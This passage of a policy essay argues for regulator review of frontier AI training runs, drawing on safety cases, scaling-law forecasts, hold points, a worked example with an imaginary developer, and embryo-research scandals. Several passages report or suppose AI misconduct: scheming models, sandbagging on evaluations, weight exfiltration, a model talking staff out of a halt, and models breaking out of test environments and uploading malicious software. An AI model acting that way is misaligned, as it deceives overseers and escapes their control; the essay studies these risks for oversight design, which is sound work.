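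METR cannot overrule Anthropic when the two disagree. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators accepted that the risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An ESCRO committee that doubted a project could withhold approval, whereas METR could only publish its doubts. Publishing does have some effect. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, and the company prepared a revision.

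### Whether the evaluators are independent

Amodei has compared evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can send its evaluators home, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors. Gyges also cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He thinks METR's staff would fail the independence rules for company auditors.

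The October terms meet part of this criticism, since Anthropic gave up its veto and accepts that evaluators should not hold its shares. But the company still decides who comes in, how long they stay and what they must leave out. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also shown some willingness to let METR in. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which they and Anthropic had the AI agents they use internally assessed. All four took part by choice, so a company with something to hide could have declined.

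Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that AI companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, because researchers have not settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the investigators. An AI committee would have to do some of the science on which its decisions depended, whereas an embryo committee could at least count embryos and read consent forms.

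### Making an internal committee answerable

A law could keep review inside the company while limiting the company's control over it. The regulator could appoint some of the committee's members, pay them from a levy on developers, and protect them if they reported a concern to it. These members could then report dangers to the government while still keeping trade secrets from the public, which would answer the complaint of the lawyer Douglas-Jones interviewed. The company would also have to send the regulator a record of every approval, refusal and change, so that the regulator could compare committees.

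Such committees would work best under a national regulator, which could decide on the largest runs and leave smaller runs and routine changes to approved runs to the committee. A company might be tempted to describe a major change as minor to avoid the regulator's review. The regulator could discourage this by re-examining a random sample of the committee's decisions and taking over its cases if it found that the committee had been too lenient.

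## Judging a training run before the model exists

A reviewer who rules on a training run before it starts has no records of the new model, whereas METR's reviewers could examine records of models that Anthropic had already trained.

Embryo reviewers also decide in advance, but they know much more about what they are approving. When Kathy Niakan applied to edit human embryos, nobody knew how they would develop without the genes she planned to disable. But the HFEA knew each step of the procedure, and it knew that work on each embryo would end within 14 days. In AI, as Belfield points out, people often learn what a model can do only after training or even release.

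There is still no reliable way to establish whether a planned model will have a given set of dangerous abilities, although forecasting has improved since 2023. *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”* (Fist, Depp and Withers, 2023), which researchers at a Washington think tank sent to the White House in July 2023, made the same point.

### The safety case

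Belfield proposes safety cases for training runs. A safety case is a structured argument in which the applicant has to show that an activity is safe, so the regulator does not have to prove that it is dangerous. Companies that build and run nuclear power plants already have to make one.

Belfield would ask for evidence about the model's expected abilities and risks, information security details, and testing plans. The table combines these with the contents of the training application in *Certified Safe*. It also adds conditions for stopping and, as in embryo licensing, a statement of purpose.

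| Part of the safety case | What the developer sets out | How a reviewer could check it before training |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the model is for, and why a smaller one would not do | Try the company's existing models on the same work |
| Computation and data | The size of the model and the amounts planned for each stage | Chip reservations and samples of the data |
| Forecast abilities | Expected test scores at each stage, with error ranges | Repeat some small runs; compare past forecasts with results |
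| Security of the weights | Who might steal them, and what would prevent it | Inspect the data centre and hire experts to attack it |
| Safeguards for internal use | Who may use the model, for what, and who monitors it | Test the monitoring on an existing model |
| Tests during training | What evaluators will measure, and when | Run the same tests on the previous model |
| Conditions for stopping | Which results would halt the run, and who can halt it | Rehearse a halt |

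Only the third row is a forecast of what the model will be able to do. A developer could base its case on that row by arguing that the model will be too weak to cause serious harm. METR relied mainly on the models' weakness when it judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but this argument becomes less convincing as models improve.

The developer could argue instead that the model would do no serious harm even if it turned out stronger than expected, because it would have no internet access, thieves could not reach its weights, and staff would notice trouble and stop the run. Most of those precautions exist before training starts, so a reviewer can inspect them. The reviewer should require stronger precautions when the forecast is less certain.

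*Certified Safe* ties the required safeguards to the developer's forecast of the model's capability. The safeguards would have to be strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the forecast. A developer that forecasts too high would pay for protection it does not need, and one that forecasts too low would risk having the regulator halt the run. A developer could avoid a halt by forecasting a very wide range, but it would gain little if the regulator based the required safeguards on the top of that range.

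Deciding how safe is safe enough is much harder. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) plans safety measures for an imagined US government project to build human-level AI. She cites the American nuclear regulator, which expects a reactor's designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years, and wants the project's board to set comparable limits for AI. But she thinks developers may be able to train very advanced models before they can make watertight safety cases for them, so she concludes that pauses are likely.

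A strict security standard could quickly become a ban. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of protection for model weights. According to Belfield, no company had reached the third level in September 2024, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A regulator that required that level then would have halted every frontier developer. That might have been the right decision, but a legislature should make it openly rather than let it result from a technical standard.

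### Forecasting from smaller runs

A developer can forecast a large model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by extending a scaling law fitted to smaller training runs. The developer then has to estimate from the loss what the model will be able to do. One method measures the probability a model assigns to the right answer, which can rise steadily while the model still does no better than guessing. Results from other models show how that probability relates to the percentage of questions answered correctly.

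The best recent forecasts of loss are very accurate. The Marin project, which develops models in the open, published its forecast for the largest model in its Delphi series before the result was known. The forecast came within 0.2 per cent of the final loss and used 1/300 of the computation of the run, according to marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of a smaller model in the series. The run used 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of California's threshold.

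Such accuracy requires many trials. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, researchers varied settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. With 4 or 16 combinations at each model size, they could not find a reliable scaling law. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 it was accurate. Their smallest models had about 4 million weights and trained in under an hour on a single chip, so even a poorly funded regulator could reproduce part of a developer's evidence.

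Extrapolation also magnifies small errors. Suppose a developer estimates the exponent b in its scaling law as 0.05 and extends the curve to a run a thousand times larger. If the true value is 0.055, the finished model will have the loss the developer expected from a run twice that size.

Forecasts of test scores have improved too, at least on average. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* fitted curves to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used them to predict scores for runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error below 3 percentage points. The fits left out any result less than 5 points better than guessing, so the method cannot forecast an ability that none of the small models has begun to show.

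A low average error can also hide the one error that matters. A forecaster who misses 19 test scores by 1.5 points each and the twentieth by 30 has an average error of just under 3 points. If the twentieth test measures skill at breaking into computer systems, the forecast has failed at its main task.

Predictions made before training could plausibly be far off. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) report that performance scales reliably on as few as 39 per cent of tasks. They also compared two studies that shared ten tasks. On three of these, the trend differed between the studies, apparently because of details such as the number of answers offered in a multiple-choice question. The researchers expect that better techniques may overcome some of these difficulties.

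Most of this research forecasts scores on general knowledge, reading, school mathematics and short programs. Reviewers worry more about long tasks that a model carries out with software tools, such as a cyberattack that takes several days. Models acquire much of that skill in post-training, which pretraining scaling laws do not cover.

### Hold points

A hold point, where work stops until a reviewer allows it to continue, can replace part of the forecast made before a run, because predicting the result partway through requires less extrapolation. Researchers can generally estimate a model's final loss once about a third of training is complete, according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*.

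Test scores may become predictable even earlier. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes using measurements from the first 80,000 training steps to forecast accuracy after 1.4 million. The forecasts used finer measures of progress than the percentage of right answers, and in the plotted examples they were typically off by one or two percentage points.

Hastings-Woodhouse would require a safety case at four stages: before pretraining, between pretraining and post-training, before the company uses the model itself, and each time it gives the model more access to systems or data. The project's board could let work continue only by a supermajority vote.

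Pretraining also needs hold points, because it takes up most of the run. In their published policies, developers promised to test models whenever "effective compute" (computation adjusted for better methods) had grown by a set factor. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the factor in 2025 was two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. Under these policies, if a developer used five times as much computation as before, with no improvement in methods, OpenAI would test twice, Anthropic once and Google DeepMind not at all.

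Another natural point to stop is when the new model's loss falls to its predecessor's. Models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, so until then the new model should be able to do little that the old one could not. *Small-Scale Experiments* notes that this pattern depends on training both models on the same data. A developer that has changed its data should stop sooner.

A half-trained model is awkward to test because it has not yet learned to follow instructions, so it may fail at tasks it could do after a little post-training. *Certified Safe* recommends measures such as fine-tuning before the tests, which evaluators could do on a copy. They also have to consider that a capable model might deliberately do badly. A hold point gives evaluators a real model to study, but they may still misinterpret its behaviour.

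Problems can also arise between hold points, so Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a run immediately, as Toyota's assembly-line workers can by pulling a cord. Senior staff would have to approve a longer stop. The person who carries out the order would have no contact with the model, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of it.

Developers have recently slowed or paused work voluntarily, at times they chose. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Hold points agreed before a run would be predictable, and an inspector could use chip records to verify that training had stopped.

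### A worked application

Suppose a developer, Marlow, used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to pretrain its current model and wants to use five times as much for the next. It plans to train a model with 2 trillion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^26 FLOP. It asks for another 20 per cent for post-training. Marlow has reserved 200,000 H100 chips, which at half their top speed would finish pretraining in about 70 days. At $2 an hour each, the chips cost $9.6 million a day, or about $670 million for all of pretraining.

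Marlow files its safety case in March and hopes to start training in June. It confidently forecasts that the part of the loss above the floor will fall by 8 per cent. It is much less sure about hacking. The current model can complete 30 per cent of a set of realistic break-ins on a closed test network. Marlow expects the new one to complete 50 per cent by the end of pretraining, with a range of 35 to 70.

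The reviewers ask Marlow to apply the same method to its current model, using only results it had before training that model. The method gives a range of 15 to 25 per cent, but the true score was 30. Marlow's ranges are evidently too narrow, so the reviewers demand safeguards suitable for a model that scores 85. They also hire security experts, who get into an employee's account with permission to copy model weights. Marlow takes five weeks to fix this but loses no training time, because the chips are not ready yet.

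The reviewers could now refuse the application, approve the whole run, or approve it only up to the first hold point. They choose the last option, on condition that the model is not connected to the internet. The table shows the decisions they face.

| Decision | Main evidence | Reviewers' choices | Cost of a wrong approval | Cost of a wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Safety case and inspections | Approve to day 14, ask for changes, or refuse | Marlow starts a model that it cannot protect or control | Months of delay to a useful model; rivals may move ahead |
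| Day 14: as much computation as the current model | Loss and test scores, compared with the forecast | Continue or pause | Reviewers miss an early warning, but can still act on day 28 | $9.6 million a day |
| Day 28: twice as much | The same, with a new forecast for the end of the run | Continue, require better security, pause, or end the run | The model outgrows its safeguards | $9.6 million a day, or $270 million already spent if the run ends |
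| Day 70 of training: pretraining complete | Tests on a copy with some post-training | Allow post-training, restrict it, or lock the weights away | Post-training makes a dangerous model better at acting alone | A $670 million model lies unused |
| Before internal use | Tests of the finished model and of Marlow's monitoring | Allow some staff and tasks, allow all, or refuse | The model sabotages research or escapes | Marlow loses its help, including with safety research |

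On day 14 the loss is very close to the forecast and the hacking score is 31 per cent, so the reviewers let training continue. By day 28 the score is 62 per cent, above Marlow's forecast range of 32 to 55 for this stage, so the reviewers order a pause. Marlow traces the jump to a large amount of new programming data and now expects a final score of 80, with a range of 65 to 95.

The top of that range is above 85, the score the reviewers used to set the safeguards. Marlow therefore has to give fewer people access to the weights and let the experts attack its systems again. The pause lasts nine days and costs $86 million. At the end of pretraining the model scores 78, within the revised range, and the reviewers allow post-training without internet access.

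Marlow's safety team gets two weeks to work with the model before anyone uses it to develop its successor. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a similar rule. It will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

The reviewers preferred to approve the run in stages because they could justify a pause on much weaker evidence than a refusal. As a rough illustration, if refusing the run would cost Marlow and the public $10 billion and a disaster would cost $10 trillion, refusal would have to cut the chance of disaster by more than one in a thousand to be worthwhile. Nobody can estimate the risk of a training run that precisely, and the cut would be smaller if a rival trained a similar model anyway. The nine-day pause would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of disaster by just one in 100,000.

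### Use inside the company

Much of the danger in Marlow's case arises before any customer sees the model. Apollo Research explains why a company might keep its most advanced systems for its own use. AI researchers are among a company's scarcest and most expensive staff, so a model that can do their work may be worth more in-house than on the market. It could also help a leading company extend its lead, which gives the company a reason to delay selling it or never sell it.

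Apollo Research concentrates on two dangers. One is that a company might unknowingly hand its research to a scheming model, one that covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Such a model could gather computing power and influence the design of its successors. The other is that a company's research could suddenly speed up, giving it enough economic and political power to threaten democratic institutions before outsiders noticed.

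Apollo Research recommends measures for companies to adopt themselves. Companies would test a model for scheming before using it internally, limit access to those who need it, and set up a board and a separate team to oversee internal use. They would also tell selected government agencies what the model can do before they start using it, and prepare joint emergency plans. Apollo Research cites precedents in the rules for dangerous germs, new chemicals and pesticides, which include limits on who may handle a substance and how.

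A law could require these steps just before internal use, without any review of the training run, but internal use, unlike a release, has no clear starting date. An engineer may try a half-trained model on her own code the week it appears. In post-training, the model may practise tasks with real software tools, so it is already acting while the company is still training it. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a powerful enough model could copy its weights to outside computers before training ended.

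Some models have already acted outside their test environments. Gangwar mentions models that broke out of theirs and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software. Reviewers who want to control what a model can reach during training need to agree on limits with the developer before training starts.

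### Whether to wait for the finished model

An opponent could accept all this and still object to review before training, because the reviewer would be guessing and a wrong guess could deprive the public of a valuable model. A review before release would examine a real model and could still keep it from customers. *Certified Safe* partly agrees, suggesting that regulation might begin with approval before sale and add approval before training once models become more attractive to thieves.

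The objection is right that nobody can predict particular abilities well enough to justify refusing a run on a forecast alone, except perhaps when a developer's own figures point to a clearly intolerable model. But most of a safety case is not a forecast. In Marlow's application, the most serious problem before training was an employee's account through which intruders could copy weights. The experts found it by attacking the system, and it would have been just as dangerous even if Marlow's forecast had been perfect. A review before release would have found it only after the weights had been exposed for months.

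Regular inspections of data centres, like those at other dangerous sites, would probably be enough for runs that repeat what others have done, without a review of each run. A much larger run needs its own review because the safeguards that suited the last model may not be enough for the next one, and someone has to decide how much more protection is necessary. The forecast helps with that decision even when it is rough. If it turns out to be wrong, the reviewers can correct the safeguards at the next hold point, as they did on day 28.

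A regulator with few experts could limit its review before training to security, monitoring and the conditions for stopping, which ordinary inspectors can largely check. It could save its experts for the hold points and the decision on internal use, when there is a model to test.

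## How embryo research rules were broken or avoided

Marlow, the imaginary developer in the worked application, asked for permission, answered honestly and stopped when the reviewers ordered a pause. Most embryo researchers have done much the same. A few have started without approval, deceived their reviewers, forged a document or finished their work in another country. Six cases since 1993 are known in enough detail to compare.

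### An ethics board that heard afterwards

In 1993 Jerry Hall, a reproductive biologist at George Washington University, and his colleagues separated the cells of 17 early human embryos to produce 48 embryos, according to *Ethical and Policy Issues in Human Embryo Twinning* (2009). They wanted to give infertile couples more embryos for transfer. Hall used abnormal embryos with extra sets of chromosomes, which could not have become babies, and destroyed them when they had 32 cells.

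Hall presented the results to the American Fertility Society in Montreal on 13 October and won a prize. Ten days later, according to BioWorld, he and the director of the university's IVF clinic were on national television. The work started a national debate about embryo research, which The Independent reported Hall's group had hoped to do.

The audience in Montreal did not know that Hall had done the experiment without first getting approval from an ethics board. Federal rules required this approval for research on human subjects, and most large institutions had promised to apply those rules whoever paid for the work. McCarthy explains in *When OPRR Comes Calling* that Hall's board received his plan only after the experiment was done. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin changed her view of the experiment's ethics when she learned this.

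The board might well have approved Hall's research. *Report on Human Cloning through Embryo Splitting* notes that some commentators saw no serious problem with such research, though others worried about where it would lead. In June 1994 the university's president ordered Hall to destroy all his data. Six months later it was still unclear whether he had, according to Deseret News' *University to destroy cloning project data* (1994). The method was public by then, so the order could punish Hall but not stop the technique from spreading.

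### Federal equipment and a vague rule

Mark Hughes worked on preimplantation genetic diagnosis, which helps couples avoid passing on a serious disease. A doctor removes one or two cells from an embryo of 8 to 16 cells, a laboratory tests their DNA, and the couple choose an unaffected embryo. *Human Embryo Research*, a briefing for Congress, reports that the technique had led to 29 healthy births worldwide by 1994 (Stith-Coleman, 1998).

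From January 1996 the funding rider forbade spending federal money on research that destroyed embryos or put them at risk. Hughes used equipment that NIH had paid for to analyse DNA from embryos, and NIH dismissed him in 1997. In February 1997 the health department wrote to remind every institution that held its grants that investigators could not use NIH resources for such work. *Directive on Human Embryo Research* (Callahan, 1997) reproduces the letter. In June NIH's director, Harold Varmus, agreed at a House hearing that Hughes had violated the ban.

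Members of the U.S. Congress (1999) brought up the Hughes case again in a letter to the health secretary, though they didn't explain how NIH had found out. They were attacking Harriet Rabb's opinion, which let NIH fund experiments on stem cells that others had derived. They pointed out that nobody had accused Hughes of destroying embryos with NIH equipment either. They argued that if testing an embryo's DNA broke the rule, experiments on cells from a destroyed embryo must break it too.

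The two situations differ because Hughes's results could lead a couple to discard an embryo that still existed, whereas a stem cell researcher's results come too late to affect the embryo. But a scientist reading the rider in 1996 would have struggled to see that distinction in it, and Hughes lost his position under a broad reading that the department declined to apply to stem cells two years later. He moved to Michigan and continued testing embryos with private money.

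### Hwang's missing eggs

Hwang Woo-suk, a veterinary scientist at Seoul National University, announced in *Science* in 2004 that his team had derived stem cells from a cloned human embryo. In 2005 he announced eleven more stem cell lines, matched to patients. The university later concluded that he had no cloned stem cell lines.

Hwang had also misrepresented where his eggs came from, claiming that all the donors were unpaid volunteers. Donating eggs involves weeks of hormone injections and a surgical procedure, so the number of eggs and donors indicates how much risk women took for the research. The table compares the figures in his papers, which Clay reports in *Hwang Woo-suk's Use of Human Eggs for Research 2002-2005*, with the official counts that BioEdge collected in *Hwang’s Egg Count Rises*.

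| Who counted | Eggs | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Hwang, in the 2004 paper | 242 | 16 |
| Hwang, in the 2005 paper | 185 | 18 |
| Seoul National University, January 2006 | 2,061 | 129 |
| National Bioethics Committee, a month later | 2,221 | 119 |
| Prosecutors | 2,236 | 136 |

The official egg counts are about five times Hwang's total of 427. Part of the gap may be innocent, because the university counted all the eggs four hospitals had supplied over three years (The Korea Times, *Public Calls for Stricter Ova Regulation*, 2006), some of which may have gone into other experiments. But the university's panel found that the team had used at least 273 eggs for the 2005 paper alone, not 185 (Murray and Peterson, *Interactive Case Study*).

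According to Clay, 85 of the women received money or other benefits. Some got the equivalent of about $1,400, and others a discount on their own fertility treatment. When a woman's eggs were divided between her treatment and the research, the better ones went to the research. Several women were so ill after the procedure that they needed hospital care.

Two of the egg donors were junior scientists in Hwang's laboratory. According to the university's findings in Bioethics Today's *Hwang Woo-suk Fabrication*, his team passed round a form in May 2003 on which female technicians could agree to donate, and Hwang went with a student to the hospital. The National Bioethics Committee concluded that at least one junior researcher had signed under pressure and in Hwang's presence (AsiaNews' *The Hwang case, researcher did not give eggs freely*).

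The ethics board at Hanyang University Hospital reviewed the plans for the experiments and for obtaining the eggs, and believed it had approved the work in advance. In May 2004 *Nature* reported that women from the laboratory had donated eggs. Hwang denied it and blamed a researcher's poor English, and members of the hospital board supported him. The hospital was not a neutral party, since BioEdge reports that its medical centre had given Hwang eggs without the donors' consent.

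The government was no better placed to ask questions. The president's science adviser had co-authored the 2004 paper, and in June 2005 the science ministry named Hwang its first "Supreme Scientist" and gave him the equivalent of $15 million. According to Murray and Peterson, shares in South Korean biotechnology companies had tripled after the second paper. Even after the egg payments became public, a health ministry official said that nobody should judge the donors or the team by Western standards.

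### How Hwang was exposed

Ryu Young-joon, a doctor, led the stem cell group in Hwang's laboratory and co-authored the 2004 paper. He left the laboratory that year. In 2005 he wrote to PD Notebook, an investigative television programme, partly because he feared that Hwang was about to test cells on an injured boy. The programme broadcast its doubts about Hwang on 22 November.

Two days later Hwang admitted that his junior staff had donated eggs and that he had known this when he denied it (Pincock, *Hwang admits ethics lapses*). Anonymous scientists then noticed duplicated photographs in the 2005 paper and posted them online. On 23 December a university panel announced that Hwang had faked the results for at least nine of the eleven lines, and he resigned (McCook, *Hwang faked results, says panel*).

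Cyranoski's *Woo Suk Hwang convicted, but not of fraud* reports that in 2009 a judge gave Hwang a suspended two-year sentence for embezzlement and breaches of the bioethics law but cleared him of fraud. An appeal court cut the sentence to 18 months, still suspended, and the Supreme Court upheld that in February 2014, ten years after the first paper. Hwang also lost his licence for stem cell research (HeraldK's *Top court backs sacking of stem cell scientist Hwang*), though he had long since moved on to cloning dogs.

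Ryu, the whistle-blower, arguably suffered more than Hwang. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, reports that he received threats, hid with his family for six months and had to leave his job. In *Cloning whistle-blower* (Lee, 2014), he said he thought the values that had made Hwang nearly untouchable still dominated South Korea.

### Consent taken on trust

President Bush approved stem cell lines for federal research in 2001 on the condition that the couples who donated the embryos had given informed consent and had not been paid. NIH relied largely on assurances from the laboratories that supplied the cells.

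In 2008 Robert Streiffer, a bioethicist at the University of Wisconsin, published a study of the consent forms, which he had obtained from NIH through a freedom of information request. Some forms described a limited piece of research and did not make clear to couples that cells from their embryo might keep multiplying for decades in laboratories around the world. Streiffer concluded that the consent behind some of the lines was inadequate, and Stanford University stopped its scientists from using several of them.

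The problem in this case was defective paperwork, not invented data or a coerced student. The paperwork was at least seven years old, and by then scientists had spent years experimenting on the cells. No one was penalized. NIH later changed its practice, perhaps because of the episode. After President Obama's 2009 order, its reviewers examined the consent behind each line, and in 2010 they rejected dozens of lines from a Chicago clinic because the consent form had asked donors to give up legal claims.

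### A forged approval

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, wanted to make children who could not catch HIV. His team recruited couples in which the man had the virus, fertilised the women's eggs in a dish and used CRISPR to disable a gene that HIV usually needs to enter cells. Twin girls were born in autumn 2018 and a third child in 2019.

Health ministry rules from 2003 barred Chinese clinics from altering the genes of embryos intended for a pregnancy. Provincial investigators concluded that He Jiankui had forged a Shenzhen hospital's ethics committee approval for his gene-editing trial, which the hospital denied ever having considered. The investigators also found that other people had given blood in place of the fathers, because clinics would have turned away men with HIV. Doctors who knew nothing about the editing transferred the embryos.

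On 25 November 2018 a reporter at *MIT Technology Review* revealed the project after finding documents that He's team had posted on a public register of clinical trials. Within hours, He released videos announcing the births, which he had already been preparing to publicise. Three days later he defended his work at a scientific meeting in Hong Kong.

In December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. *Gene-Altered Twins Face Uncertain Future* (Evans, 2020) quotes Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, as saying that the experiment "basically broke every single principle of ethical medical research".

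Several American scientists had known of He Jiankui's plans, and at least one knew about the pregnancy months before the birth. Some tried to dissuade him, but none alerted the Chinese authorities or went public. It is not obvious whom they should have told, since their own universities' ethics boards had no authority over a trial in Shenzhen.

### Finishing the job abroad

John Zhang, who runs a fertility clinic in New York, treated a Jordanian woman who had lost two children to a disease of the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. In 2015 he moved the nuclear material from one of her eggs into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria and fertilised it. He made the embryo in New York, but it was transferred to her womb in Mexico, where, he said, there were no rules. She gave birth to a boy in April 2016.

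Britain had just legalised this kind of treatment under licence. In the United States, the FDA had maintained since 2001 that the treatment needed an approved application, which Zhang did not have. He could still have applied when he made the embryo, because the rider that stops the agency from considering such applications came a few months later.

*New Scientist* reported the birth in September 2016, with Zhang's cooperation, and he presented the case at a conference the next month. In August 2017 the FDA wrote to him, objecting that he had made the embryo in the United States without permission and sent it abroad, and that his company was still advertising the technique. No prosecution followed. Doctors could also learn less from the case because the boy's parents did not want further testing unless he needed it, whereas a proper trial would have planned for years of follow-up before it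 began.

More recent ventures have announced their plans before doing anything a regulator could punish. In 2025 at least three American companies said they wanted to make embryo editing safe enough for parents to use. Preventive, in San Francisco, raised about $30 million from private investors, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The company said it would confine itself to laboratory research until it knew whether the technique was safe. Press reports that year said it had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Bootstrap Bio had considered operating in Honduras. Manhattan Genomics planned to begin with animals.

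None of them had announced a pregnancy by the end of 2025. Editing an embryo in a laboratory with private money is legal in much of the United States, so they could do the early work at home and would need to go abroad only for the last step, as Zhang did.

### Who found out

| Case | Rule | How it came to light | Delay | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Ethics approval before starting | Hall sent the board his plan afterwards and announced the results | Months | An order to destroy the data |
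| Hughes | No federal money for research that harms embryos | Unclear | About a year at most | Loss of his NIH position |
| Hwang | Voluntary egg donation and, from 2005, a ban on trading eggs | A former colleague, working with journalists | Three years from the first eggs | Loss of his post and licence; a suspended sentence |
| Approved cell lines | Informed consent from couples | An outside scholar read the forms | About seven years or more | None |
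| He | No pregnancies from edited embryos; ethics approval | A journalist, hours before He's own announcement | Weeks after the birth | Three years in prison and a fine |
| Zhang | FDA permission | His own publicity | Five months after the birth | A letter |

Two of the six researchers or groups revealed their own work, and He Jiankui was about to reveal his when a journalist exposed him. A colleague and journalists exposed Hwang, and an academic with no official role exposed the consent forms. The body responsible for review made none of these discoveries. McCarthy credits the board at George Washington University with noticing Hall's violation, but the violation was obvious because the application was for an experiment that was already over.

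Reviewers do catch some violations. McCarthy, a former head of the federal office that enforced the rules on human subjects, wrote that ethics boards were the most common source of reports of violations. They would discover that a project had started without approval or had departed from its plan. Scientists who judge grant applications also spotted problems. One group received a proposal to take brain tissue from healthy volunteers and quickly asked whether any board had approved it.

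Cases like these rarely make the news, because someone stops them early or they turn out to be minor. The famous cases became famous partly because they got past the reviewers, so the table makes review look worse than it is.

The table also leaves out undiscovered violations, which makes the rules look better than they are. Hall, Hwang, He and Zhang all wanted people to know what they had achieved. A doctor who secretly edited an embryo for a wealthy couple would not appear in the table, and neither would a laboratory that grew an embryo for 16 days but recorded 13. Nobody can estimate the number of undiscovered violations from the six known cases.

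### Why the checks failed

Simple checks would have exposed the worst deceptions. Anyone who telephoned the hospital in Shenzhen would have learned that He's approval was false. Anyone who compared the egg records at four Korean hospitals with the numbers in Hwang's papers would have seen that they didn't match. Streiffer only had to ask for the consent forms and read them. In each case, the people who could have checked had accepted a document from someone who stood to gain if they believed it.

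Insiders often knew more than the reviewers but were less free to speak. The women who gave eggs in Hwang's laboratory depended on him for their careers, and Ryu went to the television programme only after leaving the laboratory. He Jiankui's American acquaintances had less to fear but also stayed silent, which suggests that people who know about a violation may not report it if nobody is responsible for receiving reports.

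Hwang's success also made him harder to supervise. By 2005, a Korean official who questioned him was challenging a national hero, the president's adviser and investors in a rising stock market. The two local ethics boards that reviewed his work deferred to him, and the National Bioethics Committee did not investigate properly until after the scandal broke. It then investigated thoroughly, so it had evidently lacked the will more than the ability.

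In other cases, the rules did not clearly cover what researchers did. Hughes worked with DNA from embryos under a rider that did not mention such DNA, and Zhang split one procedure between two countries. British law also had a gap, because a court held that cloned embryos fell outside the statutory definition of an embryo. When the law is unclear, researchers may sincerely believe that they are complying with it, as Hughes may have, or they may count on the regulator doubting that it could win in court.

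Even when the facts were clear, the available penalties often did not match the misconduct. The Korean courts cleared Hwang of fraud, and his bioethics offence was reducing the medical fees of women who donated eggs. Making gene-edited babies was not a specific crime in China in 2018, so prosecutors charged He with practising medicine without a licence. China's parliament later added a specific offence to the criminal code, with effect from 2021.

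### Why most researchers obeyed

McCarthy judged in the mid-1990s that compliance with the American rules had improved over 30 years and was high. The health department (HHS) told Congress that it had written the funding rider's restriction into its grant policy, notified scientists and was ready to punish violations. Both statements come from officials describing systems they ran, so neither proves much on its own.

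Better evidence comes from researchers who stopped experiments they wanted to continue. The Cambridge and Rockefeller teams both ended their embryo cultures at about 13 days because of the fourteen-day rule. British law required the Cambridge team to follow the rule, but only professional guidelines bound the Rockefeller team in New York.

After the Hwang scandal, South Korea tightened control of cloning research. *Cryopreserved Human Oocytes and Cord Blood Cells*, a Korean nuclear transfer study from 2020, lists approvals from both a university board and a national one. The study used eggs that patients had stored frozen for five years and then agreed to donate, so no woman had to undergo egg retrieval for the experiment. Readers still have to take the authors' word for the approvals, as they did with Hwang's papers, but two boards are harder to deceive than one, and readers can check with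 either.

Scientists mostly obey because their careers depend on other people's approval. A result does little for a biologist's career unless a journal publishes it, and journals ask for proof of ethical review. *Science* retracted both of Hwang's papers, and no journal has published He's account of the twins. A university scientist also needs grants, students willing to join the laboratory, and colleagues who will supply cells. Someone caught cheating can lose all of these long before a court reaches a verdict.

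Universities have their own reasons to make sure their scientists follow the rules. The federal office could suspend an institution's permission to run human studies with public money. It did so at Duke University for four days in 1999, and at Johns Hopkins in 2001 after a healthy volunteer died. Hundreds of researchers who had done nothing wrong had to stop work, which gave deans a strong reason to check their colleagues' paperwork.

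The rules were also fairly easy to obey, because American scientists usually had a lawful way to do what they wanted. Mother Jones' *Regulating the Researchers* (1998) gave the example of John Gearhart of Johns Hopkins, who was experimenting on human embryo cells to study how tissue develops, three years after Congress passed the funding ban. But according to Stith-Coleman, an NIH panel had warned in 1994 that without federal money and rules, private embryo research would continue without consistent scrutiny. Most of this private research took place in the country's 300 or so IVF clinics, where an outsider would have struggled to learn what anyone was doing.

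A clinic funded by patients' fees can operate without grants, journal publications or a dean's approval, but potential customers still have to hear about its services. Zhang's advertising gave the FDA grounds to object more than a year after the boy was born.

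## Detecting and punishing a training run without permission

Embryo research needs little more than a room with an incubator, a microscope and some embryos, so outsiders usually hear about an illegal experiment only if somebody talks. A frontier training run is hard to hide because it needs a building full of specialised chips and as much electricity as a small city. But most companies that can afford such a run already own several of these buildings and use them lawfully every day. A regulator could therefore know where the chips were and still not know that some of them were training a model without permission.

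### How much equipment a run needs

Chips lose some of their speed while they wait for data and for each other, so suppose each Nvidia H100 delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum. A run of 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, then takes

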